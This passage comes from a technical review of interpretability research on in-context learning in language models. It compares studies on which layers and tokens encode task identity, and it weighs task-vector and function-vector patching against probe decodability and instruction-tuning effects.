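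Han and colleagues also tried eight tasks, each defined by a set of weights, in two groups of four. The weights overlapped within each group but not between groups. Hidden states for the two groups separated early in training, but those for tasks within a group never did. A model can thus represent task identity only coarsely, in which case whether a study finds the task decodable depends on whether it compares tasks across groups or within one.

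### Compression, then expansion

Jiang and colleagues found a similar midpoint with a different measure, task-distance normalized variance (TDNV), which is low when each task's states cluster tightly and lie far from those of other tasks. One set of five tasks maps letters to letters, such as the next letter or the capital. Another maps lists to elements or properties, such as the first item or the length. They mainly used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, gave it 100 prompts per task with 15 demonstrations each, and read the state at the last separator, which is the answer position.

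In both sets, and in the two combined, TDNV fell through the early layers and rose again through the later ones. Jiang and colleagues call the two stages compression and expansion. (The ICLR conference version of the paper is titled *From Compression to Expression*.) The same U shape appeared in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and Mamba. Mamba carries a running summary of the text from token to token instead of using attention, so the pattern does not depend on attention heads.

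Two other measurements, task-vector accuracy and early-exit accuracy, help explain the turn. To measure task-vector accuracy, Jiang and colleagues took the hidden state at the answer position of a prompt with demonstrations and a dummy query, inserted it at the same layer into a run on a new query without demonstrations, and checked whether the model did the task. Early-exit accuracy is the accuracy of the predictions produced by applying the model's output step to a middle layer, as the logit lens does. Task-vector accuracy rose up to the layer with the lowest TDNV and then fell. Early-exit accuracy stayed low up to that layer and then rose quickly.

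The hidden state at the turning point thus works best as a description of the task that can be reused on other queries, while later states increasingly contain the answer to one query. This would also explain why TDNV rises. The first item differs from list to list, so the states for the "first item" task move apart as the answer forms, even if they all still encode the task.

To see how information reaches the final token, where the model predicts the answer, Jiang and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much that connection matters for the prediction. In layers 1 to 14, the important connections ran between tokens within each demonstration. In layers 15 and 16 they led to the final token, and from layer 17 on they linked the query with the final token. This suggests that much of the task information reaches the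 final token in the middle layers, after earlier layers have collected it elsewhere in the prompt.

**The number of demonstrations.** Two prompts with the same query and no demonstrations are identical, so their hidden states are too. As Jiang and colleagues added demonstrations, the states of each task moved off in a direction of their own. They derived a rate for this movement in a simplified model with a single attention layer, where each demonstration is one vector drawn independently from the same distribution. If h(K) is the state after K demonstrations, its average is

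E[h(K)] = (1/(K+1)) · E[h(0)] + (K/(K+1)) · E[h(∞)]

The average state is a mixture of its value with no demonstrations and the value it would approach with unlimited ones. Four demonstrations move it 80% of the way from the first to the second, and 15 move it 94%. The simplified attention leaves out the softmax, so these exact percentages may not hold in real models. But at the most compressed layer of a real model, the remaining distance shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The demonstrations also have to be new, because TDNV and accuracy hardly changed when Jiang and colleagues lengthened prompts by repeating the same ones.

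Accuracy stayed almost level until about 40% of the demonstrations were wrong, then fell quickly. TDNV rose at every layer as the share of wrong demonstrations grew, and the U shape disappeared when all of them were wrong. A wrong demonstration did more damage later in the prompt. It raised TDNV most at the separator of the next demonstration, and the effect faded as correct demonstrations followed.

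**Size and training.** Among Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, the larger ones reached a lower TDNV in their middle layers and did the tasks better. These models are all very small by current standards, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes. In checkpoints of Amber-6.7B, TDNV was flat across layers before training, and the U shape deepened as training went on, so the architecture alone does not produce the pattern.

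### The GPT-2 result and its vocabulary problem

In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) found that tasks became distinguishable at a later layer. They trained logistic probes on three versions of GPT-2 to sort prompts into sentiment analysis, addition and factual questions (guessing would score 33%). For each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens in the prompt, and they repeated the training on ten random data splits. In gpt2-medium, accuracy rose sharply after the midpoint and approached 90% in the final layers. In gpt2, it rose steadily with depth. In distilgpt2, it was highest around layers 5 and 6. Raja and Vats call these the middle layers, but distilgpt2 has only six layers.

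These curves are weak evidence about how models infer a task from examples. An addition problem contains numerals and a movie review does not, so the words alone should identify the category, and averaging over all tokens makes that information available to the probe from the earliest layers. Raja and Vats did not compare their probes with classifiers trained on the words or the input embeddings.

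On the final layer, the probes scored 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for gpt2 and 73% for gpt2-medium, surprisingly far below what they should be able to reach from the words in the prompts alone. The gpt2-medium score is also hard to reconcile with the figure of nearly 90% for that model's final layers. The probes probably had too few prompts to learn from. If so, accuracy may have risen with depth only because the later states were easier to fit with little data.

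### Reasoning models and mixtures of experts

For the open-weight models of 2026, the closest studies measure how a model groups tasks. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles in which a few examples show how a hidden rule turns one grid of colored cells into another. Each puzzle has a label for its layout and one for its action, such as recoloring, removing or moving objects. They gave each model three examples and recorded the hidden state at the closing bracket of the third output grid, before the model had seen a query or written any reasoning. For each puzzle, they averaged this state over eight different sets of examples.

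Their score is the probability that a puzzle is closer to one with the same action than to one with a different action, so chance is 50%.

| Model | Score at layer 0 | Highest score | Layer of the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 61.6% | 73.4% | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.5% | 69.7% | 30 |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.4% | 68.4% | 34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.9% | 67.9% | 20 |

In the early layers, the states were grouped mainly by the puzzles' layout, and in later layers mainly by their action. Most of these curves have no sharp peak. Qwen3.5-27B still scored 70.5% at its final layer, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.3%.

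At layer 0, each model already reached roughly half to two-thirds of its highest margin over chance. Layer 0 here must mean the output of the first layer, because the closing bracket has the same vector in every prompt before that layer. A single round of mixing information between tokens was enough to produce that much grouping.

Much of this early grouping reflects how the grids look. Mondorf and colleagues repeated the comparison for Qwen3.5-27B using only pairs of puzzles with the same type of layout and similar grid sizes, colors and numbers of changed cells. The score dropped substantially in the early and late layers, but at layer 39 it fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. Visual features alone, without the model, scored 60.0%. This is some of the best evidence that middle layers contain information about the task beyond its surface features, though the controls cover only the features the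 researchers measured.

Grouping tasks by action differs from identifying each task. Two puzzles can both involve recoloring but have different rules, and a model could distinguish all 1,600 puzzles at layer 5 but not group the recoloring ones until layer 39. Averaging over eight sets of examples also removes most of the variation within a task, which TD and TDNV both include.

GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many smaller networks, called experts, in place of one MLP, and a router chooses which experts process each token. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) reports that the model has 36 layers with 128 experts each, and that four of a layer's experts process each token. The model's highest score, at layer 20, is therefore at a relative depth of about 0.56.

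Routers can also show where tasks become distinguishable, because each router is a linear classifier on the hidden state, with experts as its classes. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) counted how often OLMoE, which has 16 layers with routers, used each expert on 80 prompts about code, math, stories and facts. A logistic classifier given the counts from all layers identified the category 92.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Routing differed least between categories in the early layers and most around layer 13, a relative depth of 0.81. But these prompts, like those of Raja and Vats, differ in vocabulary, and they state the request in words instead of showing it by examples. The hidden states may also distinguish the categories before the layer where routing differs most.

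The profiles of task identity itself come mostly from ordinary transformers released by 2025, plus the Mamba models. All these models have open weights, because outside researchers cannot record the hidden states of closed models.

### Why some studies find "early" and others "middle"

The main results differ in nearly every choice that could move the layer:

| Study | What had to be told apart | Where the researchers read it | Result |
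|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | six similar rules and Null | just before the answer | TD peaks at relative depths of 0.41 and 0.47 |
| Jiang and colleagues | letter and list rules | last separator | TDNV lowest in the middle layers |
| Cheng and Zhang | eight quite different tasks | last token of the demonstrations | 100% accuracy by layer 4 of 28 |
| Cheng and Zhang | the same eight tasks | first token of the query | accuracy peaks at layer 12 of 28 |
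| Raja and Vats | three broad categories | average of all tokens | accuracy rises after the midpoint in gpt2-medium |
| Mondorf and colleagues | actions across 1,600 puzzles | end of the third example | grouping peaks at about 0.56 in GPT-OSS-120B |

The two rows for Cheng and Zhang come from the same model, tasks and classifier, so the difference between them must come from the token. Accuracy at the first token of the query peaks at a relative depth of 0.43, close to the peaks Han and colleagues found. This token has to receive the task information from earlier tokens.

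The layer at which tasks can be told apart also depends on how similar they are. Cheng and Zhang's set includes capitalizing a word, doubling a number and judging sentiment, whose outputs hardly resemble each other. XOR and XNOR have the same inputs and the same kinds of outputs, so a model can distinguish them only by relating each output to its input. That probably happens at a later layer than for Cheng and Zhang's tasks.

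Some of the conflict is only verbal, because "early" often describes the onset and "middle" the peak. The same curve can have an onset at layer 4 and a peak at layer 15. Han and colleagues give the layer of the peak, while Cheng and Zhang's 100% at layer 4 means that the onset is at layer 4 or earlier.

The model's training can also shift the best layer. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) compared which layers are most useful in different kinds of language model for jobs such as classifying sentiment or news topics. The median relative depth of the best layer was 0.54 for decoders, the kind of model discussed here, 0.17 for encoder-decoders, and 0.73 for encoders, which read text in both directions. Sentiment and topic are properties of a text rather than tasks shown by examples, but the results suggest that the best layer in one kind of model may not be the best in another.

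The choice of measure matters most after the middle layers. States from the same task spread out as each one comes to encode the answer to its own query, which worsens TD and TDNV but need not hurt a linear probe. A linear probe could therefore still identify the task perfectly up to the last layer, despite the late decline that Han and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues report. Neither group trained such a probe at the answer position. Training one on the states they measured, with the same matched tasks, would show whether the task becomes harder to decode in the later layers or only less prominent.

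## Which tokens carry the task, and does the model use what a probe finds there?

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about the task, but not that the model uses that information. In October 2023, two groups took activations from prompts with demonstrations, inserted them into prompts without any, and found that the model often did the demonstrated task. Later researchers tried this at other tokens, and it mostly didn't work, even where a probe identifies the task perfectly.

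### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, started from the guess that a model's early layers might compress the demonstrations S into a vector θ = A(S) that describes the rule, and that its later layers might apply this rule to the query x, giving the answer f(x; θ). The architecture does not enforce this division, because the answer position can attend to the demonstrations and the query at every layer. The early layers may therefore mix the query into θ, and the later layers may use the demonstrations directly.

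The two-run procedure that Jiang and colleagues later used to measure task-vector accuracy rules out both. In the first run, the model processes a prompt such as "apple → red, lime → green, plum →", where "plum" is the dummy query, and the researchers save the last arrow's state after some layer L. In the second run, the model processes only "corn →", with the saved state patched in at the same layer. The saved state cannot depend on "corn", and nothing else in the second run indicates that the task is to name a color. If the model answers "yellow", the saved state must contain the task. Hendel and colleagues call this state a task vector.

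They tried this on 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, and swept L to find the best layer. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer. The peak came at a similar layer number in LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers, so its relative depth was lower in the deeper models. At the best layer, patching preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the model reached with demonstrations. Results for individual tasks varied widely, as these figures for LLaMA 7B show:

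| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector only | Demonstrations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 3% | 94% | 88% |
| Previous letter | 4% | 52% | 53% |
| First item of a list | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Last item of a list | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| French to English | 15% | 66% | 70% |

The sweep and a probe's accuracy curve measure different things. Patching fails at early layers if attention has not yet brought the task to the arrow. It can fail at late layers because too few layers remain to apply the rule to a new query, or because the saved state already contains the answer for "plum". A probe might still identify the task perfectly at such a late layer, so the decline in patching accuracy does not show that the task has disappeared.

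### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues began with a similar experiment. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of many antonym prompts and added the average to the last token's state in a prompt with no demonstrations. When they did this at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a more effective vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to that token.

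They first recorded each head's average output on ordinary prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the demonstrated outputs so that the examples no longer showed a consistent rule, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its average. The head's causal effect is

CIE = p(correct answer, head replaced) − p(correct answer, shuffled prompt)

If the model gives "dry" a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.15 after the replacement, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.10. Todd and colleagues ranked the heads by their average effect over prompts and tasks. The top ten of GPT-J's 448 heads were mostly in its early-middle layers. The function vector for a task is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs.

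The ten heads attended mostly to the output tokens of the demonstrations, which suggests that they collect task information from those tokens and write it to the answer position. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the compatible conjecture that a task vector is a linear combination of the preceding demonstrations.

Adding the function vector at layer 9 of GPT-J raised accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. Adding the average hidden state instead raised it to only 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten demonstrations. In every model, the vector worked best in the early-middle layers, and its effect dropped sharply in later ones. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers computation in the later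 layers, because a vector that simply promoted the right output words should still work near the end of the network.

### One effective colon among many readable tokens

Li and colleagues asked whether other tokens in the prompt would work as well. They used pretrained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Each demonstration had the input after "Q:" on one line and the output after "A:" on the next. This gives five format tokens that are the same in every task: the "Q", the colon after it, the newline, the "A", and the colon before the answer.

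Once the prompt contained one complete example, linear probes could identify which of the 14 tasks it showed from nearly any of these tokens, with almost perfect accuracy. Some of the tasks differ in vocabulary, so Li and colleagues also probed nine list tasks that share one, such as choosing the last of five words or reversing a list of three, and accuracy remained high. These tasks still differ in how many words they take and return, so the control doesn't rule out every surface cue. A classifier given only those two lengths could sort the nine tasks into five groups and identify the right task 56% of the time.

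Patching gave a very different result. Li and colleagues copied each format token's hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations to the same token in a prompt without any, and searched for the best layer. Patching the colon before the answer restored most tasks. Patching the other four tokens restored almost none, though it partly worked on a few tasks. They attribute these partial successes mainly to answers that begin with the same token as the input.

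Patching the hidden state at the first "Q" could fail because that state does not contain the task in a usable form, or because later layers do not use task information from that token. Li and colleagues tested this by moving states between tokens. The state from the colon after "Q" partly restored some tasks when they placed it at the answer colon, so it contained usable information that had little effect in its original place. In Qwen3, the state from the answer colon also restored some tasks when placed at other tokens. The effect of a patch seems to depend on both the content of the state and its location.

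The representation a probe can read also partly overlaps with the one that makes a patch work. At layer 29 of Gemma 3 27B, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on format tokens other than the answer colon, then tested it on the answer colon. It was right every time on the simpler tasks and 74.5% of the time on the list operations, where guessing would score about 6%. They then found the 20 directions along which the states at the answer colon varied most. For the simpler tasks, 40 to 60% of the classifier's direction lay within these 20, compared with 10 to 25% for the list operations. When they discarded everything outside the 20 directions, accuracy stayed near 100% on the simpler tasks but fell to 34.8% on the list operations. These measurements compare only geometry, and a direction along which the states vary a lot need not be one that makes the patch work.

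Two of the 14 tasks ask how many colors or fruits appear among three words. For example, the correct color count for "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". The Gemma models improved at both tasks as they saw more demonstrations, but even after 32 demonstrations, task vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy on them. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires tracking intermediate results, which a single vector may not be able to trigger. They report that the same two tasks transferred poorly in Qwen3, although one of their figure captions lists a different set, including English-to-French translation.

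In prompts that combine several tasks, a task vector can apply to only one part of the answer. When Li and colleagues tested prompts whose answer was an antonym followed by a company name, the vector from the answer colon restored only the antonym. To restore the company name, they had to patch the comma before it. In Gemma 3 27B, patching in a state from the matching comma in a prompt with demonstrations gave 41% accuracy on the next part, compared with 0.3% for a state from the answer colon. The model seems to assemble an effective representation of each subtask just before producing that part of the answer.

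**Beyond a single vector.** Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, give a reason why one fixed vector may not be enough. For any attention head, the output u with demonstrations in the prompt is exactly

u = w·u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the demonstrations, w is the share of its attention that goes to other tokens, and b is what it takes from the demonstrations. A head with 80% of its attention on the demonstrations has w = 0.2, so they both add b and shrink the rest of its output to a fifth. The first term depends on the query, and a fixed vector cannot reproduce that. Xiong and colleagues instead average w and b over several prompts and apply them at every layer and token. They call the result a task operator. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was:

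| Task | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Linguistic | 76% | 71% | 76% |
| Translation | 66% | 30% | 68% |
| Deduplicate | 34% | 2% | 24% |
| Reverse | 22% | 1% | 31% |

Which tokens matter also depends on the task. When Xiong and colleagues restricted the operator in Qwen3-4B to the fixed tokens around the query, accuracy stayed at 100% on Uppercase but fell from 39% to 8% on Reverse. Reverse also needed the operator at the query's own words and at the answer tokens as the model generated them. For tasks like Reverse, it is probably a mistake to look for a single token that carries the task.

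### Patching the demonstrations instead

In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Cheng and Zhang's classifier identified the task perfectly from the last demonstration token, but patching one token at a time never changed which task the model performed, at any of the 28 layers.

In Cheng and Zhang's experiments, a target prompt gives five demonstrations of one task, such as repeating a word ("cat" becomes "cat cat"). The patch is the average state over ten prompts for a source task, such as capitalizing a word. A transfer occurs if the model does the source task after patching. They also replaced the last demonstration token's state at layer 14 with zeros or random numbers, and the model still did the target task perfectly, so it evidently did not need that token.

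When they then patched all the demonstration tokens together at layer 8, the model capitalized the word 96% of the time in prompts that asked it to repeat the word. Patching only the demonstrated outputs gave 94%, and patching only the inputs gave 0%. On average over three pairs of tasks, replacing ten of the roughly 19 output tokens gave 10% transfer, and replacing all of them gave 90%.

The layer mattered a great deal:

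| Layer patched | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, capitalizing into repeating | 5% | 15% | 96% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 10% | 8% | 5% |

The decline after layer 8 is probably because the heads have started copying the task to later tokens by then, so changing the demonstrations comes too late. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a similar movement in a simpler setting, where the model completes a sentence with a noun from an earlier one. Patching the noun worked in early layers, and patching the final token worked in late ones. Cheng and Zhang's transfer also worked best at a relative depth of about 0.3 in three other small models, where transfer for the same pair ranged from 40% to 90%.

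The 96% is far from typical. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs of their eight tasks, though their full table averages 12.3%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. The average is hard to interpret because some transfers seem impossible by construction. Seven pairs have doubling a number as the source task, but none of their target prompts has a number as the query. The model cannot double "cat", and all seven pairs scored 0%. In the other direction, capitalizing transferred to the number-doubling prompts 100% of the time, but capitalizing "5" just gives "5". Cheng and Zhang propose that this asymmetry arises because some output templates are more general than others, but the choice of inputs may be enough to explain it.

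The text also overstates how completely their controls blocked transfer. It reports 0% transfer for random source states, noise and shuffled positions, but the accompanying table shows 55% for shuffled positions when the source task was capitalizing and the target task was repeating, compared with 95% when the positions were in order. An appendix attributes this partial success to positions that happened to line up. For this pair, the order of the patched states mattered, but less than a strict template would imply.

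### Why single-token patching works in one study and fails in the other

Hendel and colleagues could change the task by patching one hidden state, but Cheng and Zhang could not. Hendel and colleagues patched the answer position of a prompt without demonstrations. Cheng and Zhang patched the last demonstration token, a separator or the first query token, none of which the model predicts the answer from, and left the other demonstrations of the rival task in the prompt.

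If the heads collect the task from the outputs of all five demonstrations, replacing the last output leaves four that still show the old task. A patch at the answer position, which comes after this collection, replaces the result.

The rival demonstrations alone cannot explain the difference, because Hendel and colleagues also patched prompts that contained some. They gave the model demonstrations of one task and inserted the task vector for another at the answer position:

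| Task in the demonstrations | Task in the inserted vector | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to gerund | 95% |

The model mostly performed the inserted vector's task rather than the one demonstrated in the prompt, so the position of the patch seems to matter more than whether the prompt contains examples of a different task. The list result is weaker evidence than the others. LLaMA models returned the first item 77 to 96% of the time without any demonstrations, so a patch that merely disrupted the original task might have had the same effect.

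In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) also changed a model's output by intervening at a single token while the prompt contained demonstrations of a competing task. For example, Kim took the output of an MLP at the final token of a prompt that matched names with foods and patched it into a prompt that matched names with sports. The MLPs were at relative depths of 0.75 to 0.92. Averaged over eight models, a patch from another prompt of the same category preserved 114% of the demonstrations' effect, while one from a different category preserved only 0.9%. This is clear evidence that one late token can control the category of the answer. But Kim measured the total probability of words in a category, such as 50 food words, and an MLP so late in the network may promote those words directly without representing the task.

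A difference between models is an unlikely explanation, since Xiong and colleagues' task vectors reached 87% on Uppercase in a Llama 3.2 model of the same size. Cheng and Zhang averaged over ten prompts and still got 0%, while Hendel and colleagues could use the hidden state from a single prompt. These results count against Cheng and Zhang's proposal that function vectors work because averaging over prompts captures information spread across the demonstrations. The obvious next step is to patch the final colon in Cheng and Zhang's prompts.

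Cheng and Zhang also added noise to the first query token, which reduced accuracy by 53 to 100% at layers up to 14 and by at most 7% from layer 16 on. They conclude that this token is necessary for the task. But it is also the start of the word the model has to transform, so the noise may just have destroyed the input.

### Is the task only an output format?

Cheng and Zhang argue that the demonstrations' hidden states encode templates for the output, such as "one word" or "a word, a separator and a word", rather than abstract rules. If they are right, a probe for task identity mostly detects the format of the answer.

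The main evidence comes from tasks that share a rule but differ in format. Capitalizing a word did not transfer to a version that adds a period, and giving a word's length as "5" did not transfer to giving it as "five". Repeating a word with a space between the copies did transfer 90% of the time to a version with a comma.

Other results fit the idea less well. Transfer was 0% for "CAT" and "CAT." but 96% for "CAT" and "cat cat", although the first pair looks more alike. The task of repeating a word twice transferred perfectly to a task that repeats it N times when N was 2, and never when N was 3 or 4. Cheng and Zhang take this as strong evidence that the number of output tokens matters. But when N is 2, the two tasks appear to have the same correct answer, so a patch with no effect would score 100%. In a separate analysis, the pair that transferred best had different average token counts,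 and pairs with equal counts transferred 0 to 10% of the time.

Cheng and Zhang also patched between sentiment tasks with different labels. The source labels replaced the target labels 95 to 100% of the time when the two sets were "positive/negative" and "good/bad", but only 25 to 55% when one set was "+/−". They interpret this as an abstract sentiment template. A simpler reading is that the patched output tokens contain the label words and the model copies them.

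Todd and colleagues tested a related idea, that a function vector is no more than a list of likely output words. Applying the model's output step to their vectors often gave such words. The vector for naming a country's capital gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", for instance. They then constructed new vectors that matched the 100 most likely words of each original, and used them in its place:

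| Task | Original function vector | Vector with the same top 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% |

The output words account for much of the effect on capitals but very little of the effect on antonyms, probably because capitals are a limited set, while almost any adjective can be an antonym.

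Hendel and colleagues' results rule out the strongest version of the format hypothesis, in which a task vector specifies only the form of the answer. "Next letter" and "previous letter" both take one letter and return one letter. Without demonstrations, LLaMA 7B got these tasks right 3% and 4% of the time, and the matching task vectors raised this to 94% and 52%. Returning the last item of a list has the same inputs and output format as returning the first, which the model does by default. The task vector for returning the last item raised accuracy from 3% to 100%.

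A weaker version is much more plausible. Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors for one relation differed sharply between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so these vectors clearly contain information about format. If every task in the set has its own format, as most of Cheng and Zhang's tasks do, a probe can reach 100% accuracy from format alone. That accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model also represents the rule at the probed token.

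### What probes read and what changes behavior

Several 2026 studies tried to measure the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses, though mostly for properties other than the task in an in-context prompt.

Differences in prompt vocabulary alone can produce this kind of gap. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* found that in Chameleon-7B, which handles both text and images, a full probe separated two tasks perfectly at every layer because their prompts used different words. Interventions, however, had their effect in a narrow region around layer 5. A probe limited to the single direction used in the intervention was somewhat more informative. It identified layers 0 to 15, a range that includes the region where interventions worked but is much wider.

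Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, found a similar problem with three benchmarks that supposedly require deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, probes told the benchmarks apart with 100% accuracy. When they removed the variation associated with the source of each question, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. This control may be too strict, because each type of reasoning came from one benchmark, so removing the source would also remove any real difference in reasoning. In their steering experiment, which avoids this problem, they found no significant link between the separation and the mode of reasoning.

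A more direct test is to remove the direction that a probe uses. If ŵ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the intervention replaces a hidden state h with

h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

and leaves everything else in h unchanged. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) applied this to models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could read many properties of the puzzle, but removing their directions did about as little damage as removing random ones. This does not prove that the models ignore those properties, since a property may be stored along several directions and the probe needs only one.

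Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down the direction of a probe that detects from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's hidden states whether a statement is true. The autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a sum of learned features, only some of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists.

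Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. So the probe detected some features the model uses, along with a larger number that it uses less. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference was smaller, with 12.2% of answers changing for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

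Steering can also succeed where the logit lens fails. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors on 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, the vectors improved the model's answers even though the logit lens could almost never find the right answer at any layer of the unsteered model. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, and answers generally became readable only at layers 28 to 32. The logit lens tests for the answer rather than the task, so despite the paper's title, these results do not show that probes cannot decode the task. A vector that specifies the task and leaves the answer to later layers should produce this pattern. Nadaf's prompts also name the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vectors did not have to supply it alone.

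The evidence so far on whether models use task identity in in-context learning comes from replacing whole hidden states. Neither Li and colleagues nor Cheng and Zhang removed only the directions that their classifiers used. Removing only those directions at the answer colon, with tasks that share inputs and output format, would directly test whether the model depends on the signal that the probe detects.

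## When is the task decodable if it is given as an instruction?

An instruction usually names the task, so a probe may be able to decode the task from the words alone. When Han and colleagues named the operator in their binary-number prompts, task decodability was high from the first layers, but this does not show that those layers already represented what XOR means. Early decodability is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents the task's meaning when the prompt gives an instruction than when it gives demonstrations, unless the test rules out decoding from the wording.

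### Separating the task from its wording

Consider two prompts with the same query:

> Give the opposite of this word. wet:

> Translate this word into French. wet:

A probe on the word "opposite", or on the average of all the tokens, can distinguish the tasks at layer 0. A probe on the final colon can still do so just by recognizing that word after the first layer, because a single attention head in that layer can copy part of the word's vector to the colon.

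Testing the probe on paraphrases it did not see in training is stricter. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, had Llama 3.1 405B write many instructions for each task. Those for antonyms include "Create an opposing term", "Identify the antithesis of this word" and "Reverse the semantic meaning". A probe trained on the first two could not recognize the third just by matching words. But related words such as "opposing" and "reverse" may have similar vectors even before the first layer, so accuracy on new paraphrases at layer 0 is the baseline for later layers.

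Word order allows an even tighter control. "Return the first item, not the last" and "Return the last item, not the first" contain the same words, so the average of their token vectors is identical at layer 0. If a probe on the average distinguishes them at a later layer, the model must have processed the order of the words. (It may still have recorded only which word follows "Return the", so this control works best together with new paraphrases.)

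### Layer bands in an instruction-tuned model

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model further on instructions paired with good responses. In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) made an early attempt to find which layers this training changes. They tuned Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on more than 60 language datasets, with ten instruction templates for each. They also tuned a separate specialist copy of the model on each dataset alone. They reasoned that if the general model arranges a dataset's prompts the same way as that dataset's specialist, it has encoded the specialist's information about the task.

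To compare the arrangements, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA) on the hidden states at the last token. For each model, they subtracted the dataset's average state and then took the dot product of every pair of prompts. If K_ij is the dot product for prompts i and j in the general model and L_ij is the one in the specialist, then

CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² · Σ_ij L_ij²)

CKA is 1 if the two arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

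The pretrained model resembled the specialists less and less with depth, and from the middle layers on the similarity varied widely between tasks. It stayed high for sentiment analysis and low for translation and summarization. Instruction tuning changed this pattern:

| Layers | Zhao and colleagues' name | Similarity to the specialists after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | shared | lower than in the pretrained model for many tasks |
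| 10–15 | transition | high for all tasks |
| 16–32 | refinement | still high, though somewhat less so |

The transition band lies at relative depths of 0.31 to 0.47, close to where Han and colleagues found that tasks shown by examples separate best. CKA does not measure task identity, so this does not show that instructed tasks also become decodable there. CKA subtracts each dataset's average, and a nearest-centroid classifier uses those averages to distinguish tasks. If every translation prompt moved by the same large vector away from the sentiment prompts, a probe could separate the two tasks perfectly, but neither task's CKA would change.

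The better evidence on task identity is a set of plots made with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep near neighbors together. At layer 1, the pretrained and instruction-tuned models formed similar clusters. Between layers 10 and 15, the tuned model's task clusters became more distinct than the pretrained model's, and they became even more distinct in later layers. The clusters alone are weak evidence because the datasets also differ in vocabulary, length and subject. The difference between the two models is more informative because both read the same prompts. But the plots don't measure decoding accuracy, so they don't establish the layer at which the task first becomes decodable.

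Zhao and colleagues also tested seven datasets left out of the instruction tuning. In the higher layers, the tuned model again resembled the specialists more than the pretrained model did, but the similarities varied widely and no transition band appeared. The sharp change at layers 10 to 15 may therefore reflect training on the tasks used in tuning rather than a general point at which models recognize an instruction. All of these results come from a single 2023 model tuned with LoRA.

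### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues took a causal approach, adapting Todd and colleagues' function vectors from demonstrations to instructions. For each task, they kept the five instructions on which the model was most accurate. They then averaged each attention head's output at the last token over 100 prompts that the model answered correctly, 20 per instruction.

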